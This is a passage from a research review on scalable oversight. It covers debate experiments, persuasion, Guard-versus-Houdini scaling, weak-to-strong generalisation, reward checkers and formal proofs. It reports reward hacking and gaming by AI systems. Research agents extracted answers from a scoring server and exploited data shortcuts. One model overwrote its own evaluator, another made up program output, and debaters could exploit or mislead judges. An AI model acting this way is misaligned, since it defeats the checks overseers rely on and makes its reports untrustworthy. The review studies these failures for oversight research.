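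*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) shows that stable arguments exist when enough independent evidence supports the claims that people judge. This condition excludes long chains in which every step must hold. Someone must also establish that the evidence is independent, which is difficult for the correlated results that go into a safety assessment. In the discussion below their post, Barnes praised the technical work but didn't think it should much change people's views on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Barnes doesn't think the protocol solves the original physics examples, and suggested that the honest debaters in those experiments may have used the wrong tactics and could perhaps have found several independent lines of evidence.

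That seems the most promising way to use the result. An engineer could support the bridge calculation with a load test and a second calculation by a different method, so that the conclusion wouldn't depend on any single step. Mathematical proofs can rarely be made robust in this way, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a program such as Lean check the steps and using debate for the rest.

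Another commenter asked what would happen if people consistently rated negative-sounding claims as improbable. The prover writes and chooses the subclaims, so it could exploit this bias. Irving agreed that systematic bias is a big issue and can undermine these methods even if debaters find every flaw the judge would recognise. Irving also said the argument depends on the two systems having similar abilities, and that a much stronger prover could lead the debate into areas where the estimator has no defence.

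### Judges who could not read the text

The best-known experiments with human judges use reading comprehension questions about stories of around 5,000 words, which the debaters can read but the judge can't. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) summarise the results in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short debates did not make judges more accurate. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate worked better than "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer. Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 that debates between stronger language models also helped weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive improved the results.

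Persuasiveness had the opposite effect in consultancy. As Recchia and colleagues note, Khan and colleagues found that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate. This comparison supports the main idea of debate, that having an opponent can make persuasive skill help the judge. But the consultant in these experiments had to defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agreed would be right only half the time. Real assistants usually try to give the right answer, so consultancy was a weaker rival to debate in the experiments than it is in practice.

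The experiments also test whether debate helps judges who lack information more than whether it helps judges who lack ability. The judges could probably have answered many of the questions if they had been allowed to read the story, and a debater could help them a lot by quoting the right passage. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reports that many of the judges' errors in Michael and colleagues' consultancies arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. But quoting a line of a difficult proof may not help a judge who can't follow the proof.

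In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out that the advantage of debate shrinks when the judge can see the passage, which suggests that some of the gain came from finding evidence rather than from better checking. They therefore tested AI judges on programming and logic tasks with nothing hidden. One model proposed a solution, and a critic could agree or disagree with it. In three of five pairings, debate clearly improved the judge's verdicts compared with hearing only the proposer, and reduced its false positive rate by 7 to 10 percentage points.

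In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and debate made no difference. The judges in these pairings also tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of checking it. Further rounds of rebuttal had no measurable benefit in any pairing, so a single critique provided almost all of the benefit. With only five pairings, this remains a hypothesis about when debate helps, but a developer could test in advance whether the critic recognises wrong solutions better than the judge does and whether the judge checks the critic's objections.

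### Two experiments from 2026

Carro and colleagues tested human judges on ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. The debaters, both copies of Claude Opus 4.5, had no private text to quote from, and each made three statements of up to 100 words. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief about their topic, such as that supersonic aircraft never existed. The study collected 507 judgements across five conditions.

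| Procedure | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvements from debate alone and from the weighted vote were statistically significant. The researchers calculated the votes from judgements they had already collected, so the last row doesn't come from a separate experiment. When groups of judges discussed the question after a debate, their accuracy hardly changed (63.0% before, 62.2% after).

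The result shows that debate can correct false beliefs, but 57.6% is close to the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. The debate group also started well below the consultancy group, which left it more room to improve. With roughly a hundred people in each condition, the nine-point difference between their final scores could be due to chance. Many of the questions depended on facts that a person could look up, so they don't show whether debate would help someone follow a difficult argument.

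Judges' confidence was some guide to their accuracy. Judges who had read a debate were right 61.3% of the time overall, and 75.0% of the time when they reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100. But only 27.6% of judgements met that threshold, so a developer who trained only on those would get more accurate labels but discard nearly three-quarters of the data.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, examined whether rhetoric can change a verdict. They had 369 people each read one AI debate about a detective story they had not read, then choose between two suspects. In most of the debates, one side used a technique designed to exploit a bias: repeating an early piece of information to anchor the judge, using logical fallacies, adding jargon or making longer arguments. The researchers applied these techniques equally to the side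 accusing the culprit and the side accusing an innocent suspect.

The techniques moved verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them. Estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was significant by itself. Speaking order had a larger effect, with judges right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. If both orders were equally common, overall accuracy was about 52%.

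Two features of the study may exaggerate the effect of rhetoric. The researchers kept only manipulated debates that had changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges. They also left the other side's statements unchanged, so the opponent could not point out a fallacy or object to the jargon, which is part of an opponent's role in a debate. The study therefore shows that judges often don't notice manipulation on their own, but not how they would respond if a capable opponent pointed it out.

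Judges who correctly identified the manipulated side chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Among judges who explained their decisions, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. These results suggest that directing judges' attention to physical evidence might improve their verdicts, but an experiment would have to test this, because more careful judges may have been better both at noticing such things and at reaching the right verdict.

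Barnes argues that future experiments should use better informed and trained judges and test whether those judges reach the right answer very reliably, rather than whether debate beats a baseline by a significant margin. Neither of the 2026 studies comes close to that standard. Judgements that are right 58% of the time could still be of some use in training if the errors were random, but the detective study suggests that debaters could learn to cause errors.

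Training may make debate more or less effective. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that debate reduced how much systems trained on feedback from AI judges exploited the judge's weaknesses. The benefit emerged during training, so tests of untrained debaters could miss it. But Carro and colleagues also describe work by Wells and colleagues in which debate training improved mathematical accuracy while the debaters learned to exploit the judge. Neither result involved human judges.

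### As the capability gap widens

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how oversight changes as the gap between overseer and system grows. They treat it as a game between a "Guard", which oversees, and a "Houdini", which tries to get past it. Each has an Elo rating for the game, and the probability that the Guard wins is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G) / 400)),

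where E_G and E_H are the ratings of the Guard and the Houdini. Equal ratings give the Guard a 50% chance, and a Houdini 400 points ahead reduces this to 9%.

A system's rating in a particular game can differ from its general capability. Engels and colleagues assume that the game rating is flat until a system is capable enough to play, then rises linearly with general capability, and levels off when further capability no longer helps. They measure general capability by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots.

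In the debate experiments, AI judges were the Guards and AI debaters were the Houdinis. More capable judges did better on a set of questions that test common misconceptions, but more capable debaters were no better at defeating the judges. On these questions, the judge's advantage therefore grows as both sides become more capable. In the test of hidden faults in code, general capability helped the Houdini more than the Guard, so oversight in a game like that would become harder as systems improved.

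The researchers also calculated the chance of success if a trusted system oversaw a slightly stronger one, which then oversaw a stronger one still. Every stage has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose that the Guard would be rated 400 points higher than an equally capable opponent, that both ratings rise one for one with capability, and that the final system is 800 points more capable than the first overseer. A single stage would succeed 9% of the time. Two stages would raise this to 25% and four to 33%, but eight would lower it to 27%. Without the Guard's advantage, adding stages would only lower the chance of success.

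With a 400-point gap in general capability and the best number of stages, the estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for the other three games. The debate figure is much less impressive than it looks, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, while random play almost never wins the other games. At this gap, debate was only 1.7 percentage points better than chance.

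These estimates extend straight lines fitted to AI judges, so they don't predict how well human judges would do. They also assume that success at one stage is independent of success at the others, that the debaters oppose each other, and that systems told to act as adversaries behave like systems trained to be adversaries. If two advanced debaters cooperated to mislead the judge, the model would no longer apply. The model is more useful for showing that developers should measure how the overseer and the overseen system each improve with capability, because a method that works today may fail once the gap between them grows.

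### Whether judges follow truth or skill

AI systems are already better than human experts at changing people's minds in written conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. On political questions, AI systems shifted people's views by 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and researched them in advance. AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations to a charity.

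Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. The human debaters wrote an average of 54 words per reply, and the AI wrote 294. When the researchers limited the AI's messages to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. When a judge has little time, the volume of information could help a false argument as well as a true one.

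These experiments measured changes of opinion on policy questions, not whether people recognised a correct answer, and only one side was trying to persuade. In a debate between two equally skilled systems, the persuasive effects might cancel out, so that people decide based on the evidence. But this isn't guaranteed, because a false answer may be easier to make attractive.

Developers can test whether debate helps judges find the truth by having a stronger and a weaker debater argue the same question twice, swapping sides the second time and using different judges. If the judges favour the correct answer both times, debate is helping. If they favour the stronger debater both times, training on their verdicts would reward skill at persuasion. Repeating the test with a limit on the length of statements would show how much of that skill comes from saying more.

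## Learning from easier tasks and using checks that need no human verdict

Assistance, decomposition and debate all aim to make human verdicts on difficult tasks more reliable. A developer can also try to do without those verdicts. One way is to collect human judgements only on tasks that people judge well, train a system on them, and count on it to do well on harder tasks too. Another is to replace the verdict with a check a program can carry out, such as a test, a measurement or a formal proof.

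### From easy questions to hard ones

Easy-to-hard generalisation means performing well on hard tasks after training only on easy ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, measured it with questions that ranged from third-grade science to college physics and computer science. They tested language models on hard questions after training on easy questions, after training on hard questions, and with no extra training. The share of the benefit that easy questions provide is

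(accuracy after easy training − accuracy without training) / (accuracy after hard training − accuracy without training).

If a model gets 50% of the hard questions right without training, 60% after training on hard questions and 58% after training on easy ones, then the share of the improvement that easy training achieves is 0.8. In the experiments, this share was usually between 0.7 and 1. Some of the "training" was only ten examples in the prompt, which can't teach a model much science. Hase and colleagues think the examples drew out knowledge the model already had.

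Easy questions are also cheaper to label, and people make fewer mistakes on them. In one experiment, researchers mislabelled college questions at twice the rate of high-school questions. Once 10% of the high-school labels and 20% of the college labels were wrong, models trained on the high-school questions did better on college questions than models trained on the college ones.

The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty widened. For college questions, the share fell from 74% when models trained on eighth-grade questions to 57% when they trained on third-grade ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) reports a sharper limit in chess, where models trained on easy puzzles improved on somewhat harder ones but did no better on the hardest puzzles than without training.

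*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), a later study, was also less encouraging. It used the results of thousands of models to rank questions by how hard models find them, divided each dataset into ten levels of difficulty, then trained models on one level and tested them on the others. Training helped most on neighbouring levels, and when the gap between levels was wide, it sometimes left a model worse than before training. School grade and other human measures of difficulty had little connection with what models found hard.

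The two studies measured difficulty differently. Difficulty for humans matters more for oversight, because it determines which questions people can label. But if a college question is only slightly harder for a model than a school question, success on it is weak evidence of how the model would do on tasks that are much harder for both people and models. The models that Hase and colleagues tested got fewer of the harder questions right, so those questions were harder for the models too, though the gap may have been smaller than the school grades suggest.

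### From weak supervisors to strong models

Burns and colleagues studied what happens when a strong model is trained on labels from a less capable supervisor. They called it weak-to-strong generalisation when the strong model outperforms its supervisor. In their experiments, a small model stood in for the human evaluator. They trained it on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers.

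The performance gap recovered (PGR) measures how far the larger model gets from the supervisor's level towards its own best level:

PGR = (strong model with weak labels − weak supervisor) / (strong model with correct labels − weak supervisor).

In an image recognition experiment, the weak supervisor was right 56.6% of the time. The strong model reached 64.2% with the supervisor's labels and 74.9% with correct ones, so

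PGR = (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6) = 7.6 / 18.3 ≈ 0.415.

The strong model recovered about 41.5% of the performance gap, which is a performance gap recovered (PGR) of about 0.415. A PGR of 0 means the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means the weak labels worked as well as correct ones.

On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model. When predicting which ChatGPT reply people would prefer, models usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Reward models make this prediction in RLHF, and Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF may scale poorly to systems more capable than people.

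They also tried giving the strong model's own opinion some weight. In this method, the training target for each example is

(1 − α) × weak label + α × the strong model's own verdict,

where α rises to at most 0.75. Suppose the supervisor gives a statement a 30% chance of being true, and the strong model judges it true. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so training now favours "true". With the weakest supervisor and the largest model, this raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method relies on the strong model being right when it disagrees, and it didn't help on every task.

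### Why the pattern of errors matters

Suppose two people each label 1,000 proofs and get 200 wrong. One makes mistakes at random. The other wrongly accepts 200 proofs that use the invalid two-divisor step and labels the remaining 800 correctly.

The first person's mistakes are random, so a model can't predict them. About 80% of the labels are right for every kind of proof, so the rule that fits them best is the correct one, and with enough examples the model can become more accurate than its labels. The second person's mistakes follow a rule, so a model matches more of that person's labels by accepting the two-divisor step than by judging every proof correctly.

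Burns and colleagues gave models labels with the same accuracy but different kinds of error. The models hardly improved on the supervisor when they could easily reproduce its mistakes, but became substantially more accurate than their labels when the mistakes were random. In another experiment, the researchers added a sentence to each question that revealed the supervisor's verdict, so that copying it took no skill. The average performance gap recovered (PGR) fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the method that gives weight to the model's own verdict.

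In the main experiments, larger models copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones. This result may not hold for human supervisors. Language models learn from human writing, so a capable one could be much better at predicting a person's mistakes than a small model's. It would then resemble the "human simulator" that gives the answer a person would have reached.

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives a mathematical account of the same effect. In its model, the student inherits the errors it can represent and filters out the rest. In one example, two sets of supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student has an error of 3 with one set and 6 with the other. The difference depends only on whether the student can represent the supervisors' largest error.

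They also prove that no amount of unlabelled data can show in general which supervisors a student should learn from, though some correct labels can. The results apply only to students whose predictions depend linearly on the labels, which excludes the usual fine-tuning of a language model.

Keeping only the labels that the supervisor is confident about does not reliably help. Burns and colleagues found that it helped when label accuracy was about 60%, but stopped helping at around 70% to 80%. *Trust Functions* (2026) cites evidence that confidently wrong labels can make training fail entirely when the new tasks differ from the training tasks.

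### AI agents that worked on the problem

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) reported an attempt to have AI systems find better methods of weak-to-strong training. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings. The weak supervisor was a model with 0.5 billion parameters, the student had 4 billion, and the task was to predict which of two chat replies was better. The agents could submit predictions to a server as often as they liked and receive a PGR score.

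Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after another five days, or 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. The comparison favours the agents somewhat, because they could score their methods as often as they liked, which let them adapt the methods to the test data. But their best method also worked on tasks they hadn't used to develop it, with a PGR of 0.94 for mathematics and 0.47 for code. Their second-best method scored 0.75 for mathematics but made the results for code worse.

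The gain did not carry over to production scale. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the project's technical account, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe a trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems. A method that had scored 0.78 in the original experiment improved the result by 0.5 points, which could have been due to chance. They suspect that they didn't draw a strong enough signal from the model, and they tried only one idea. They also note that the agents' methods tend to exploit features of the particular data and models the agents started with.

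The agents also found ways to raise their score without solving the problem:

- On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, and ignored the weak supervisor.
- On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, or grouped them by which AI model had probably written them and used the groups to predict which were correct.
- Some agents tried many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score best.
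- Agents extracted correct answers from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time and seeing whether the score went up or down.

The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and after they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. People therefore had to inspect the methods as well as the scores, disqualify entries that relied on cheating, and test the remaining ideas on other datasets. Wen, Qiu and colleagues say this took them far less time than inventing the methods would have, because they could still understand the ideas. They expect that to change if developers reward agents only for results.

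The experiment also depended on correct labels. The training methods didn't use them, but the agents chose between methods using a score calculated from them. The server could not have reported a PGR for a task where nobody knows the answers.

Anthropic later gave agents a different goal, which was to improve scores on public safety benchmarks for ten kinds of failure, such as deception and sycophancy. The agents' best method outperformed ideas from experienced researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times larger. The resulting model also remained safer in a separate automated audit, which is some evidence that the agents hadn't only learned to pass the benchmarks. Even so, Anthropic describes measuring the success of alignment research as "enormously challenging".

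### Tests and measured outcomes

A program that grades work doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. Suppose it accepts a share f of wrong outputs and rejects a share m of correct ones. If a pass earns a reward of 1, correct outputs earn 1 − m on average and wrong ones earn f. The difference is

J = 1 − f − m.

With f at 0.1 and m at 0.2, J is 0.7, so the training signal is 70% as strong as it would be with a perfect check. If the errors are random and J is positive, training still pushes in the right direction.

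*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes a model that scored 72% on a mathematics test after researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of its training questions. With correct rewards it scored 76%. But another model collapsed when researchers reversed the rewards for 30%.

As with weak labels, errors that follow a pattern can do much more damage than random ones. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, 2026) trained models to add and subtract decimals, using a checker that also accepted any answer containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", a model learned to begin with it and mostly kept reasoning properly, but its accuracy levelled off at 64%, compared with 86% under a correct checker. When the word was "python", the model learned to write code that it couldn't run and make up the output, and its accuracy fell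 to 0.6%.

Training can collapse in this way even when the checker accepts very few wrong answers at the start, so measuring its error rate in advance gives little warning. Systematically rejecting correct answers did less harm. When the checker rejected a common way of formatting formulas, the model learned to avoid that format and eventually performed about as well as a model trained with a correct checker.

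Incomplete tests are common in real programming tasks. One study that Gupta and Joshi survey sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark. For 28.5% of the sampled tasks, an automated attacker found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. Adding tests written by a language model didn't reliably help, because 61.9% of those tests rejected the correct patch.

Training on an incomplete test does not always harm the model. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) examined a set of tests that accepted incorrect programs on particular tasks. These errors inflated the training score by about 8 points but had almost no effect on accuracy on new problems. They also didn't become more common over 800 training steps, probably because the model hadn't found a general way to trigger them.

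Measured outcomes have similar limits. Suppose an agent has to make a website faster, and a program measures the average loading time. The measurement shows whether pages load faster under the test conditions, but not whether they still contain everything customers need, so the agent could score well by removing the product photographs. Someone must decide what else to measure, and if that person doesn't think of photographs, the check will miss their removal.

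The agent might also change the measurement itself, for example by editing the file that stores the loading times. Gupta and Joshi describe a model that could overwrite its own evaluator and ended up cheating in 99.9% of its attempts, solving only 1.2% of the problems. Developers can make such tampering harder by keeping the evaluator out of the agent's reach. In another set of tasks, stronger protection cut cheating from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing the success rate.

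### What a formal proof settles

Formal proof checking offers much stronger guarantees. Someone writes a statement and its proof in a language precise enough for a program such as Lean to check every step.

Lean accepted the proofs of the principal results that OpenAI announced in August 2026. This shows that the formal statements follow from the definitions and axioms in the Lean files, and nobody has to work through the most compressed steps to be sure of it.

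A person still has to judge whether each formal statement means the same as the theorem in the manuscript because, as Gupta and Joshi explain, Lean checks only that a proof establishes the formal statement.

A small mistake in the statement can change it completely. The twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. Someone might try to express it like this:

For every number n, there are two different primes p and q, both larger than n, with p − q ≤ 2.

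This statement doesn't require p to be the larger prime, an omission that is easy to overlook. If n is 100, the primes p = 101 and q = 113 satisfy it, because 101 − 113 = −12, which is less than 2. The statement therefore follows from Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. Lean would accept a correct proof of it, but that proof would bring us no closer to proving the twin prime conjecture. Adding the condition p > q fixes the statement.

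A statement is usually much easier to check than its proof because it is far shorter. But it may rest on many definitions that only a specialist can assess, and mistakes do occur. An audit of five collections of formal mathematics problems, cited by Gupta and Joshi, reported 4,833 findings, including statements that were vacuously true and others that nobody could prove.

Automatic translation introduces errors too. In one system that translated answers into formal statements and then proved them, about 15% of the accepted answers were wrong. Averaged across nine benchmarks, training with this system still worked almost as well as training with correct answers. A modest error rate may be tolerable in training if the model doesn't learn to exploit it, but it would be a serious weakness in the final check of an important result.

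### Tasks with neither an external check nor a suitable easier version

Some judgements have no external check and no easier version known to resemble them. For example, someone assessing a new AI system's safety may have to decide how much a test on a weaker system reveals about the new one. People could find out by observing the new system in use, but the answer might come too late to prevent harm. A formal proof would first need a precise definition of safe behaviour, and people would have to judge whether that definition was right.

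Developers can use benchmarks as substitutes, as Anthropic did for its ten kinds of failure. A program can then calculate the score, but a person must judge how well the score predicts the behaviour that matters.

The other route is to train on similar judgements whose answers people already know. A developer could ask an AI system to predict how one old model behaved from tests on an even older one, then compare the predictions with the records. Good results would show that the system can make such predictions about old models, but not that it can make them about a new model with abilities that none of the old ones had. As *Automated alignment is harder than you think* points out, developers have to predict how well a system will generalise to such tasks because they can't measure its performance on them directly.

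Developers know when they have no test for a task, but they may not notice when training on easier tasks has failed. The model will still answer the hard question, and its answer may look just as convincing whether it has generalised correctly or learned what its evaluators would have said.

A developer could get some warning of failure on harder tasks by training a system on the easiest judgements with known answers, testing it on progressively harder ones, and seeing where accuracy begins to fall. If accuracy falls well before the hardest cases with known answers, the developer has a strong reason not to trust the system on cases beyond them. If it doesn't fall, someone still has to judge whether the new task is just a harder version of the old ones or a different kind of task.
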